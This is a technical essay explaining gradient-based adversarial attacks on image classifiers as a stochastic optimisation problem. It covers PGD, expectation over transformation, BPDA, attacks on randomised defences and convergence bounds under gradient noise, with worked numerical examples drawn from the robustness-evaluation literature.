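# Gradient-based adversarial attacks as a stochastic optimisation problem

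## What problem does the attacker solve?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model err. Researchers have studied the problem most closely in image classification, where the attacker changes each pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice, and a network that had labelled the picture correctly now mislabels it. In a gradient-based attack, the attacker chooses a measure of the model's error, computes its gradient, which describes how the error changes with each pixel, and shifts the pixels in the direction that increases the error. The model's weights stay fixed. Training a network relies on the same computation, but it keeps the images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the error.

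Some defenders respond by randomising the classifier, so that two runs on the same picture produce different outputs and gradients. The attacker then faces a stochastic optimisation problem, in which the function to be maximised or minimised can be observed only through noise. This section starts with the noise-free problem, because the noisy one builds on its objective, constraint and basic step.

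### The constrained problem

Write an image x as a list of d pixel values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A classifier f takes x and returns K numbers z₁, …, z_K, one for each class. These numbers are the logits, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), so that logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the correct label is y, the cross-entropy loss is

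L(f(x), y) = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

In the example the loss is 0.41 if the first class is the right one and 2.41 if the third is. The attacker adds an adversarial perturbation δ to the image and tries to

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

The first condition keeps δ inside a norm ball whose radius ε is the perturbation budget, and the second keeps every pixel value valid. Most papers use the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, which makes its ball a cube. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, and its ball is round. A common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, which lets each value in an 8-bit image change by up to eight steps on its 0–255 scale.

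Without the budget the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could substitute a photograph of another object and the new label would be correct. The ball is a crude proxy for "still looks the same to a person", and it only makes sense if its radius is small enough. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) mentions an earlier defence with a reported accuracy of 70% at ε = 0.7. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into uniform grey, so the defence can only have scored 70% because the test attack was weak.

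The objective is also non-concave. On a concave function, every uphill search ends at the same highest value, but the loss of a deep network, as a function of its input, has many separate peaks, and in general nobody can certify that a given peak is the highest. To see how much this matters in practice, Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points in the ball around individual test images and compared where the runs ended. The peaks were about as far apart as random points in the ball would be, but their loss values were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than the standard search, though they acknowledged that there may be isolated higher peaks that their runs did not find.

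The attacker only needs a δ that moves x + δ across the decision boundary, the surface on which the correct class ties with another. The margin loss, maxᵢ≠y zᵢ − z_y, is negative while the classifier is right and positive once it is wrong, so any δ that makes it positive succeeds, even if the loss is far below its maximum. Cross-entropy indicates errors less precisely. With K classes, a loss below log 2 guarantees a correct prediction, because the correct class's probability p_y then exceeds one half, and a loss above log K guarantees an error, because p_y is then below the average probability, 1/K. Between those values, the outcome depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the wrong classes. For ten classes, this uncertain range runs from about 0.69 to 2.30.

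### Threat models and robust accuracy

A claim that a classifier is robust means little unless it specifies what the attacker is allowed to do, what they know and what they want. The budget and the norm define what the attacker is allowed to do. A white-box attacker has the model and can compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the same distinction among evasion attacks, its term for attacks on a trained model through its inputs.

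An attack may be untargeted, in which case any wrong label counts, or targeted, in which case the classifier must output a particular wrong class. A targeted attack minimises the cross-entropy of the chosen class instead of maximising that of the true class, under the same constraint. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, treat the targeted problem as strictly harder and prefer it on ImageNet, a large photographic data set with many near-identical classes, where an untargeted attack can succeed just by getting a German shepherd labelled as a Doberman. Robustness to untargeted attacks is the harder claim for a defender to support.

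Robust accuracy is usually the share of all test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) calculate this share only among the inputs that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. If a model labels 80 of 100 clean images correctly and still labels 40 of those correctly under attack, the usual definition gives 40% and theirs gives 50%.

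Under either definition, the measured figure depends on both the attack and the model. An attack can fail even when an adversarial perturbation exists, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack can only lower the measured value. Much of the literature on defences therefore concerns the quality of the optimiser.

### The projected gradient step

Suppose the attacker has reached some δ and wants to take a short step s that raises the loss as much as possible. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x + δ. For a short step the loss is nearly linear,

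L(f(x + δ + s), y) ≈ L(f(x + δ), y) + g₁s₁ + … + g_d s_d,

so the attacker should make the sum as large as the permitted step length α allows. The answer depends on the norm that measures the step.

Under an ℓ∞ limit, each coordinate can move by up to α independently of the others. The term gᵢsᵢ is largest when sᵢ is α for positive gᵢ and −α for negative gᵢ. The best step is therefore s = α · sign(g), and the predicted gain is α times the sum of the absolute values |gᵢ|. An ℓ2 limit instead restricts the length of the whole step, so ‖s‖₂ ≤ α. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the predicted gain Σᵢ gᵢsᵢ cannot exceed α‖g‖₂, and it reaches that value only when s points along the gradient with length α, so the best step is s = α · g / ‖g‖₂.

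The sign step ignores the sizes of the gradient's entries, so a pixel that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly. This does no harm when g is exact, but under noise the small entries are the most likely to have the wrong sign. Tiny changes do such damage because their effects add up across the inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, observed that in a linear model with n inputs and average absolute weight m, a sign perturbation of size ε shifts the output by εmn. This shift grows with n even though no pixel changes by more than ε. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with ε = 8/255 the shift is about 96 times the average absolute weight.

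A step may carry δ out of the ball, in which case the attacker returns it to the nearest permitted point. This is projection, and both balls have a simple formula for it. For ℓ∞, clip every coordinate of δ to the interval from −ε to ε. For ℓ2, leave δ alone if its length is at most ε, and otherwise multiply it by ε/‖δ‖₂. Clipping x + δ to the range from 0 to 1 afterwards does no harm to the budget, since it can only shrink the coordinates of δ. Step and projection together make up projected gradient descent (PGD), which under an ℓ∞ budget reads

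δₜ₊₁ = clip(δₜ + α · sign(gₜ), −ε, ε).

The method is called "descent" because maximising the loss is equivalent to minimising its negative. Attackers often start at a random point in the ball and may run the whole procedure several times.

In an example with two features and two classes, the correct class A has logit 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1.1 and class B has logit zero, so the classifier is right whenever A's logit is positive. The input is (0.60, 0.40), the ℓ∞ budget is 0.10 and the step size is 0.06. At this input, A's logit is 0.50 and its probability is 0.622. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the input is −(1 − 0.622) · (4, −2) = (−1.51, 0.76), and its sign is (−1, +1).

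| | δ | x + δ | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | (0.60, 0.40) | 0.50 | 0.474 |
| After step 1 | (−0.06, +0.06) | (0.54, 0.46) | 0.14 | 0.626 |
| After step 2 | (−0.10, +0.10) | (0.50, 0.50) | −0.10 | 0.744 |

The second step would have reached (−0.12, +0.12), but projection clips it to (−0.10, +0.10). The score has now changed sign, the loss has risen above log 2, and the attack ends.

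The attack fails with an ℓ2 budget of the same size, so a value of ε is meaningful only when its norm is specified. The first normalised step gives δ = (−0.054, +0.027). The second increases the length of δ to 0.12, and projection scales it back to (−0.089, +0.045). This leaves the score at 0.05, still on the correct side of the boundary. The weight vector has length 4.47, so the boundary lies at an ℓ2 distance of 0.50/4.47 ≈ 0.112, just beyond the budget.

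### From one step to AutoAttack

On a linear classifier the gradient's direction never changes, so a single sign step of length ε would have reached the same corner. This step is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. Earlier researchers had found adversarial examples with an optimiser that needed much more computation. On logistic regression, the method finds the exact worst perturbation in the ℓ∞ ball. One such model classified handwritten 3s and 7s with 1.6% error, which the method raised to 99% at ε = 0.25. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) also lists the ℓ2 counterpart, a single step along the normalised gradient, as "Fast Gradient L2".

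Deep networks are only roughly linear, and the gradient changes direction as δ grows. Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image. Iterated attacks handle this by recomputing the gradient at each step. The team did not invent the iterated version, but their 2017 paper made PGD the standard attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, they attacked a network that they had trained on adversarial examples, with a budget of eight pixel levels. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% against the single-step method, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty. Networks without such training are much less robust. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) reports that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from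 95.1% to zero under attack.

PGD still leaves choices to its user, and bad ones flatter the defence. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed two of them in particular, the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. The trouble with the loss shows in its gradient,

∇L = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σᵢ≠y pᵢ∇zᵢ.

When the classifier is so confident that p_y rounds to 1, every term in the gradient becomes zero and the attack makes no progress. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model on which almost every gradient entry was zero for this reason. Dividing the model's logits by a constant let the same attack make progress without changing any predictions.

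Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that start with a step size of 2ε and halve it whenever progress stalls, returning each time to the best point so far. One of these uses a loss that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. The third attack is a different white-box method, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

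For ordinary deterministic models, though, Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that ten steps of PGD come close to the best known attack. They offer this as a rule of thumb, without a table of results to support it. It roughly fits the CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues, where robust accuracy fell by about four percentage points between seven steps and twenty. The exceptions are models like the overconfident one above, whose gradients are misleading. Against a classifier that applied random transformations to its input, Sitawarin and colleagues' strongest attack needed more than a thousand steps before robust accuracy levelled off.

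### Randomised defences

A randomised defence is a classifier f_θ that draws fresh random numbers θ each time it makes a prediction. The defender may draw θ once per prediction, or draw it n times and either average the resulting probabilities or take a majority vote.

Randomness can enter a defence at several places. Many defences transform the input at random before passing it to an ordinary network, so that f_θ(x) = f(t_θ(x)), where t_θ might resize and pad the image, rotate it or add noise to it. Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) is an elaborate example that applies a random selection from a large pool of image operations in random order. Randomised smoothing also randomises the input. It classifies many noisy copies and takes the majority vote, which allows a proof of robustness within a certain radius.

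Other defences randomise the network instead of the input, either by sampling its weights from a probability distribution or by disturbing the activations, the values that one layer passes to the next.

Purification with random noise uses a generative model to clean an image before it is classified. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) describe two such designs in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. DiffPure adds random noise intended to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, to restore the image for a separate classifier. The other design also adds noise first, but then makes small changes to the image to raise its score under an energy-based model, which rates how natural an input is. The same model then classifies the image.

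White-box access needs a more precise definition for all of these. In the threat model of Athalye and colleagues, the attacker knows the architecture, the weights, the defence and the distribution of θ, but not the values the defender will draw at test time. The attacker can sample values of θ and compute an exact gradient for each, but these gradients will differ, and none of them necessarily matches the gradient for the defender's next prediction. PGD therefore has no single gradient g whose sign it can take, so attackers usually use the gradient of the loss averaged over θ, which they can only estimate.

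## What should the attacker maximise when the classifier is random?

Expectation over transformation (EOT) maximises the loss averaged over θ. It has defeated many defences, but no common prediction rule depends on exactly that average, and a perturbation can make the average loss large while the classifier's answer stays correct.

### Expectation over transformation

EOT began as a way to make adversarial objects. A solid object reaches a classifier only through a camera, and the attacker can't control the angle, distance or lighting. Perturbations computed for one fixed image usually stop working when the view changes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, treated the view as a random transformation t and maximised

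E_t[log p_target(t(x′))] − λ · E_t[distance(t(x′), t(x))],

where x is the original image or surface pattern, x′ is the altered one and p_target is the probability of the class the attacker wants. The second term penalises visible change as the camera would see it, and λ sets its weight. For solid objects t includes 3D rendering. That step has a simple derivative, because in a fixed pose every rendered pixel is a linear combination of pixels in the surface pattern.

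The team averaged the loss over 40 simulated views per step and 3D-printed a turtle with the resulting pattern. In 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times, another wrong class 16 times and a turtle twice. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was labelled as one in 59 of 100 photographs. The simulated views only approximated a real printer and camera, so the patterns also worked despite some error in the assumed distribution.

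In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner applied the method to randomised defences, where the defender samples the transformation and the attacker no longer has to approximate its distribution.

### Averaging the gradients

Write h(δ; θ) = L(f_θ(x + δ), y) for the loss under one draw and H(δ) = E_θ[h(δ; θ)] for its average. EOT estimates the gradient of H from gradients of h, which relies on exchanging gradient and expectation:

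∇E_θ[h(δ; θ)] = E_θ[∇h(δ; θ)].

If θ takes finitely many values, this is the rule that the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. For continuous θ, it holds when the distribution of θ does not depend on δ, h has no jumps as δ varies, and the steepness of h has a finite average over θ.

The derivative and the expectation can't be exchanged when the loss jumps. Suppose a classifier is right whenever s + θ > 0, where s is a score that the attacker can lower and θ is standard normal noise. For any single draw of θ, the error is 0 or 1 and its derivative with respect to s is zero almost everywhere, so the average derivative is zero. But the probability of error rises smoothly as s falls, at a rate of about 0.4 per unit at s = 0.

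A distribution that depends on the input does less damage. Stochastic activation pruning, one of the defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked, randomly sets activations to zero with probabilities that depend on their sizes, and therefore on the image. If q(θ | δ) is the probability of a draw, the full gradient is

∇H = E[∇h] + E[h · ∇log q(θ | δ)],

and backpropagation through each draw supplies only E[∇h]. The incomplete gradient was good enough in this case. With ten draws per step, and a repair to a numerical instability, the attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero at ε = 0.031. The defence's designers had tested it only against a single gradient step.

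When the exchange does hold, the attacker draws θ₁, …, θ_m independently and uses

ĝ = (1/m) Σᵢ ∇h(δ; θᵢ).

Each term has mean ∇H, so ĝ is unbiased. Expanding its squared error gives m squared terms, each with mean σ², and cross terms that average to zero because the draws are independent. Dividing by m² gives an expected squared error of σ²/m. The typical error is therefore proportional to 1/√m, so using a hundred draws instead of one reduces it tenfold.

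*Torchattacks* (2020), a library of attacks, implements this as a PGD step with sign(ĝ) in place of sign(g). The attacker has to average the gradients before taking the sign. If three draws give one pixel the gradients −1, −1 and +5, their mean is +1, so the pixel's value should increase, but the mean of their signs is −1/3, which would decrease it.

The attacker should also take new draws at every step. An attacker who fixes them at the start will find a δ that suits those draws. One defence randomly resizes and pads the image. Its designers attacked it with a small fixed set of patterns and measured an accuracy of 32.8% on images the classifier had originally labelled correctly. They dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner sampled new patterns at each step, and accuracy fell to zero.

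### Four objectives and the rules they match

A defender can turn random draws into a label in several ways, and each calls for a different objective. In the table, p_y refers to a single draw.

| Objective | Formula | Prediction rule it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | E[L(f_θ(x + δ), y)] | None exactly |
| Loss of the mean softmax | −log E[p_y] | Average the probabilities, take the largest |
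| Loss of the mean logits | L(E[f_θ(x + δ)], y) | Average the logits, take the largest |
| Probability of error | P(f_θ errs on x + δ) | Use one draw; roughly, majority vote |

A two-class example in which θ takes two equally likely values shows how misleading expected loss can be. Perturbation A gives the correct class a probability of 0.01 for one value of θ and 0.999 for the other, while perturbation B gives it 0.45 for both.

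| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cross-entropy | 2.30 | 0.80 |
| Mean probability of the correct class | 0.505 | 0.450 |
| Loss of the mean softmax | 0.684 | 0.799 |
| Mean logit gap, correct minus wrong | 1.16 | −0.20 |
| Loss of the mean logits | 0.274 | 0.799 |
| Probability of error | 0.5 | 1 |

An attacker who maximises expected cross-entropy chooses A by a wide margin. But only B fools a classifier that averages its softmax outputs. Under A, that classifier gives the correct class an average probability of 0.505, which is above one half, so it is still right. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the one very bad draw under A adds 4.61 to the sum, far more than the other draw. The same draw has a limited effect on an average of probabilities, because a probability can't fall below zero.

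In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) made this point about randomised smoothing, where θ is Gaussian noise added to the input. They argued that maximising the expected loss, E[−log p_y], looks for an adversarial example of the underlying network that survives noise, while maximising −log E[p_y] attacks the smoothed classifier itself. Earlier researchers had tried the expected loss on smoothed classifiers and found it ineffective.

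By Jensen's inequality, the expected loss E[−log p_y] is an upper bound on −log E[p_y]. This is useful to a defender in training, because pushing the bound down pushes −log E[p_y] down too. But an attacker who raises the bound may not raise −log E[p_y]. The turtle attack did not have this problem, because it was targeted and minimised E[−log p_target]. Once that quantity is below log 2, the average probability of the target must exceed one half.

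The remaining objectives can also conflict. Suppose three equally likely draws give the correct class probabilities of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.999. The mean probability is 0.466, so a classifier that averages softmax outputs is wrong, as is a majority vote. The mean logit gap is +1.38, so a classifier that averages logits is correct, because one very confident draw outweighs two moderate ones. With probabilities of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.95, only the majority vote is wrong.

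*Stochastic Security* (Hill, Mitchell and Zhu, 2020) defines its defence by the mean logits. The defence purifies an image with 1,500 noisy updates under an energy-based model, then averages a network's logits over many purified copies. The matching attack maximises the loss of the averaged logits. The match is exact only with infinitely many copies. With about 10 copies, the predicted label of some images changed from run to run, but with about 150 it was consistently correct.

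For a majority vote with more than two classes, the probability that a single draw is wrong is only a rough guide to whether the vote is wrong. If the correct class wins 40% of draws and six other classes win 10% each, a single draw is wrong 60% of the time, but the vote is still right. To make the vote wrong, the attacker has to give one wrong class more votes than the correct one.

How easy an objective is to optimise also matters, as well as whether it matches the prediction rule. Sitawarin and colleagues attacked a defence that averages softmax outputs and did better with mean logits than with the matching objective.

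Papers use the name EOT despite these differences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner wrote their objective as an average of class probabilities, Sitawarin and colleagues use the name for a baseline that averages losses, and Hill and colleagues use it for the loss of the mean logits. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which concerns attackers who see only outputs, uses it for averaging k answers to the same query. A claim that a defence withstood EOT therefore does not identify which objective the attacker maximised.

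### When the classifier uses a single draw

The clearest evidence that the objective itself can be at fault comes from randomised ensembles, which hold a few networks and pick one at random for each prediction. The attacker can compute the expected loss exactly by summing over the networks, so there is no sampling noise. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) proved in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that PGD on this exact expectation can still miss adversarial perturbations that exist.

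Two linear classifiers give the correct class scores of 1 + δ₁ and 1 + δ₂, and the defender picks either with equal probability. Each is right when its score is positive. The attacker's ℓ2 budget is 1.2. The perturbation (−1.2, 0) lowers the first score to −0.2, so the ensemble errs half the time, and the expected cross-entropy is 0.556. The perturbation (−0.85, −0.85) lowers both scores to 0.15, so both classifiers remain correct, but the expected cross-entropy is higher, at 0.620. PGD from the origin moves straight towards this second perturbation because the averaged gradient points along the diagonal. Expected loss therefore ranks the uneven perturbation too low here, whereas it ranked one too high in the earlier example.

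Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack goes through the classifiers one at a time. It moves towards the nearest decision boundary of each and keeps the move only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise. On a CIFAR-10 ensemble of two networks at ε = 8/255, robust accuracy was 61.10% under PGD on the expected loss and 40.71% under their attack, which is lower than the 45.66% of a single adversarially trained network under PGD. Running PGD on the expected loss with ten random restarts instead of one did not lower the ensemble's accuracy. The attack in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) also goes through the classifiers one at a time, but in random order.

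Attackers rarely use gradient ascent directly on the probability of error because the error on each random draw is piecewise constant in δ, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, as in the example of the score s. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) notes the same obstacle for majority votes estimated by sampling. Salman and colleagues usually attacked the average softmax output instead, and found that the resulting perturbations also fooled the majority vote.

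Gaussian noise offers another way round. If η is normal noise with standard deviation s in every coordinate, Stein's lemma gives

∇E[F(x + η)] = E[(η / s²) · F(x + η)],

which needs no derivative of F and holds even if F outputs only 0 or 1. The estimate is unbiased, but Salman and colleagues found the attack weak and suspected its variance. The dimensions support them. With d inputs, a draw on which F = 1 contributes a vector about √d/s long, while the true gradient cannot be longer than about 0.4/s. For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, the single-draw vector is at least about 140 times too long, and nearly all of it is noise.

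### Bias from a loss of an average

The average of m gradients is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss H, because H is an expectation. The loss of a mean is a nonlinear function of an expectation, so estimating it with a sample mean introduces bias. For the mean softmax, the attacker computes −log((1/m) Σᵢ p_y,ᵢ). Under perturbation A, the true value is 0.684. With one draw, the estimate is either 4.61 or 0.001, and its average is 2.30, which equals the expected loss. The average falls to 1.49 with two draws per estimate and to 0.74 with ten.

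Averaging more estimates reduces the noise but not the bias. An attacker who averages a hundred two-draw estimates gets close to 1.49 and still ranks A above B. Averaging the same 200 draws before taking the logarithm gives about 0.69. The bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of draws inside the logarithm. Salman and colleagues used the biased estimate in their strongest attacks and saw little improvement beyond 128 draws.

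It does less harm than the numbers suggest, because it barely affects the direction of a step. The gradient of the estimate is

−(Σᵢ ∇p_y,ᵢ) / (Σᵢ p_y,ᵢ),

and its numerator, divided by m, is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of −E[p_y]. That objective has the same maximiser as −log E[p_y]. The denominator is a positive number, which a sign step or a normalised ℓ2 step discards. The bias matters when the attacker uses raw gradients, or compares estimated losses to choose between restarts. (Taking the sign of a noisy vector distorts the step in its own way, with or without the logarithm.)

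For the margin loss, the bias can change the gradient's direction. Sitawarin and colleagues apply this loss to the mean logits and describe its gradient estimates as unbiased because the loss is linear. It is linear only while the same wrong class has the highest logit among the wrong classes. Suppose the correct class is cat, with a logit of 0.5 in both of two equally likely draws. Dog has logits of 1.2 and −1, and frog has −1 and 1. On average dog scores 0.1 and frog 0, so the true margin is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 and the classifier is right. Computed separately for each draw, the margin is 0.7 when dog leads and 0.5 when frog leads, which averages 0.6. The attacker would conclude that the classifier was already wrong, and would raise frog instead of dog in half the steps.

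The maximum of several averages never exceeds the average of the maxima, so this error always makes the attack look stronger than it is. An attacker can avoid it by choosing in advance which wrong class i to target. The loss z_i − z_y is then linear in the logits, so the expected loss equals the loss of the mean logits, and any number of draws gives an unbiased gradient estimate.

### Stand-in gradients

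Averaging also doesn't fix a gradient that is wrong in every draw. Many defences include a step with no useful derivative, such as the rounding in JPEG compression, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to attack these defences. The attacker runs the true transformation t forwards, then computes the gradient as if t were a similar differentiable function r.

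Let v be the gradient of the loss at the transformed image t(x), and J_t the matrix of derivatives of t. By the chain rule, the exact gradient with respect to x is J_tᵀv. BPDA replaces t with a differentiable stand-in r on the backward pass, which gives J_rᵀv. The simplest stand-in is the identity, which applies v unchanged to the original image and is reasonable if t(x) is close to x. The forward pass must still use t. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the stand-in in both directions, the attack failed completely against one defence and became many times weaker against another.

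For a defence that is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker averages stand-in gradients over θ. This combined attack defeated image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean images. Hill and colleagues tested their purifier in the same way, with the identity function standing in for all 1,500 updates. Researchers still combine the two techniques, and *DRIFT* (2025) uses both to evaluate a newer transformation defence.

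Extra draws help with only part of the error. If b is the difference between the average stand-in gradient and the true one, and τ² is the variance of a single stand-in gradient around its own average, the expected squared error is

‖b‖² + τ²/m.

With ‖b‖² = 1 and τ² = 4, the error is 5 for one draw, 1.4 for ten and 1.04 for a hundred, and it never falls below 1. Suppose a defence mirrors the image half the time and the attacker uses the identity as the stand-in. On every mirrored draw, the gradient for a pixel on the left is assigned to one on the right, and averaging more draws does not remove this error. A learned stand-in can have the same defect. Sitawarin and colleagues examined a small network trained to imitate random cropping, in which each output pixel depends only on inputs fewer than 11 pixels away. Cropping and resizing a 224-pixel image moves some pixels much further, and their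 attacks with exact gradients were far stronger than those using the network.

A biased gradient can still be useful. For small raw-gradient steps, the loss rises on average as long as the expected direction is less than 90 degrees from the true gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that BPDA often succeeded but needed more steps. A defender may also add bias deliberately. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes distorting the outputs that a query attacker sees deterministically, because repeated queries average out random noise but not a fixed distortion.

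## How much does gradient noise slow the attack?

A noisy gradient still points uphill on average, so an attacker who follows it makes progress. Noise slows the attack because errors in direction do the most damage on long steps, so the attacker has to take shorter ones, and more of them. Under certain assumptions about the loss, optimisation theory gives a number of steps that is always enough to reach a flat point of the loss. In the worked example below, noise raises that number from 200 to 80,000. Real attacks can finish much sooner, partly because an attacker only needs a wrong label, which can appear before the loss flattens.

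### The gain from one noisy step

The simplest analysis leaves out the budget and has the attacker step along the estimated gradient ĝ rather than its sign. H is again the loss averaged over θ. It is L-smooth if moving the input by a distance r never changes its gradient by more than Lr, so L limits how sharply H can curve. The possible gain Δ is the highest value of H minus its value at the starting point.

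For an L-smooth function, every step s satisfies

H(δ + s) ≥ H(δ) + ∇H(δ) · s − (L/2)‖s‖².

This is the descent lemma, written for gradient ascent. The middle term on the right is the gain that the gradient predicts, and the last term bounds how much curvature can reduce that gain.

With m draws per step, s = αĝ = α(∇H + n), where the error n has mean zero and an expected squared length of at most σ²/m. The error cancels out of the predicted gain on average, but it lengthens the step, whose expected squared length is at most α²(‖∇H‖² + σ²/m). The expected gain is therefore at least

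α‖∇H‖² − (Lα²/2)(‖∇H‖² + σ²/m).

If α is no larger than 1/L, curvature removes at most half of the predicted gain α‖∇H‖², apart from the noise. This leaves

expected gain ≥ (α/2)‖∇H‖² − Lα²σ²/(2m).

Now add up T such steps. The gains cannot total more than Δ, so rearranging gives a limit on the squared gradient norm, averaged over the steps and the noise:

average ‖∇H‖² ≤ 2Δ/(αT) + Lασ²/m.

A longer step makes the first fraction smaller, because the attacker covers more ground, and the noise fraction larger. The two are equal at α = √(2Δm/(LTσ²)). If the attacker uses this value, or 1/L where that is smaller, the bound becomes

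average ‖∇H‖² ≤ 2LΔ/T + 2σ√(2LΔ/(mT)).

Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, proved this result for one draw per step. The term 2LΔ/T comes from the climb itself and remains even when the gradients are exact. The other term comes from noise. Doubling T halves the climbing term but divides the noise term by only 1.41. Once noise dominates, halving the target or doubling σ therefore quadruples the number of steps.

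The result concerns the gradient because no useful guarantee exists for the loss. In *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (2017), Carmon, Duchi and colleagues recall that the computation needed to get close to the global optimum of a smooth function grows exponentially, in the worst case, with the number of input variables. So theorists look instead for a nearly stationary point, where the gradient is close to zero.

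### A worked example

Let L = Δ = σ = 1, and suppose the attacker wants an average squared gradient norm of 0.01, which corresponds to a gradient of length 0.1. With exact gradients, only the climbing term 2/T remains, so 200 steps are enough. With noise, the term 2√(2/(mT)) falls to 0.01 only when mT reaches 80,000. That takes 80,000 steps with one draw per step, or 800 steps with 100 draws per step.

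The table gives the step size that minimises the bound 2Δ/(αT) + Lασ²/m, and the number of steps that brings the bound down to 0.01. When the step size is below its limit of 1/L, the noise term already counts the steps needed to cover the distance, so the climbing term does not add to these figures. The formula includes the climbing term for attackers whose step size has reached that limit.

| Draws per step (m) | Step size (α) | Steps (T) | Gradients (T × m) |
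|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 8,000 | 80,000 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 800 | 80,000 |
| 200 | 1 | 400 | 80,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 223 | 223,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 203 | 2,030,000 |
| Exact gradient | 1 | 200 | 200 |

Averaging up to 200 draws per step reduces the number of steps in exact proportion, so the total number of gradients stays the same. Averaging reduces the noise, which allows longer steps, so the attack needs fewer of them. At m = 200 the step size reaches 1/L. Beyond that point extra draws barely help, because the steps get no longer and the attacker still has to climb the same distance. Gao and colleagues judge an attack's efficiency by its total number of gradients, and by that measure the bound gives no reason to average. Averaging can still save time on hardware that computes many draws in parallel. Experiments are needed to determine whether attacks on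 real defences follow this pattern.

The figure of 80,000 is itself higher than necessary, because the derivation replaced the factor 1 − Lα/2 with ½, although the factor is close to 1 when the steps are short. Keeping the exact factor and choosing the step size again reduces the figure to about 20,200.

### The noise floor and the choice of step size

The attacker has to know T in advance to choose the step size above. If the step size α doesn't depend on T, the term 2Δ/(αT) tends to zero as the attack continues, but Lασ²/m, the noise floor, does not change. In the example with one draw per step, the floor is 1 for α = 1 and 0.1 for α = 0.1, both far above the target of 0.01. Once the attack reaches the floor, more steps don't help, and the attacker can lower the floor only by using a shorter step or more draws per step.

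The floor is real, as a single parabola shows. Let H(δ) = −Lδ²/2, whose peak is at zero. Near the peak the gradient pulls the attacker back, while noise keeps pushing them off it. Once the two balance, the expected squared gradient is exactly

Lασ² / (m(2 − Lα)).

For L = σ = m = 1, this is 1 when α = 1 and 0.053 when α = 0.1, so it lies between half the bound and the full bound. Shortening the steps during an attack, as AutoAttack does when progress stalls, lowers the floor. Ghadimi and Lan note that increasing and decreasing step schedules both achieve rates similar to that of their constant step.

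A badly chosen step size can greatly slow the attack. In Ghadimi and Lan's analysis, a step size c times larger or smaller than the best one multiplies the noise term by (c + 1/c)/2. If the step size is off by a factor of ten, the noise term is 5.05 times larger, and the attack needs about 25 times as many steps to reach the same target. An attacker rarely knows L, Δ or σ, so part of the slowness of a noisy attack may come from a poor step size, which the attacker can correct by trying several.

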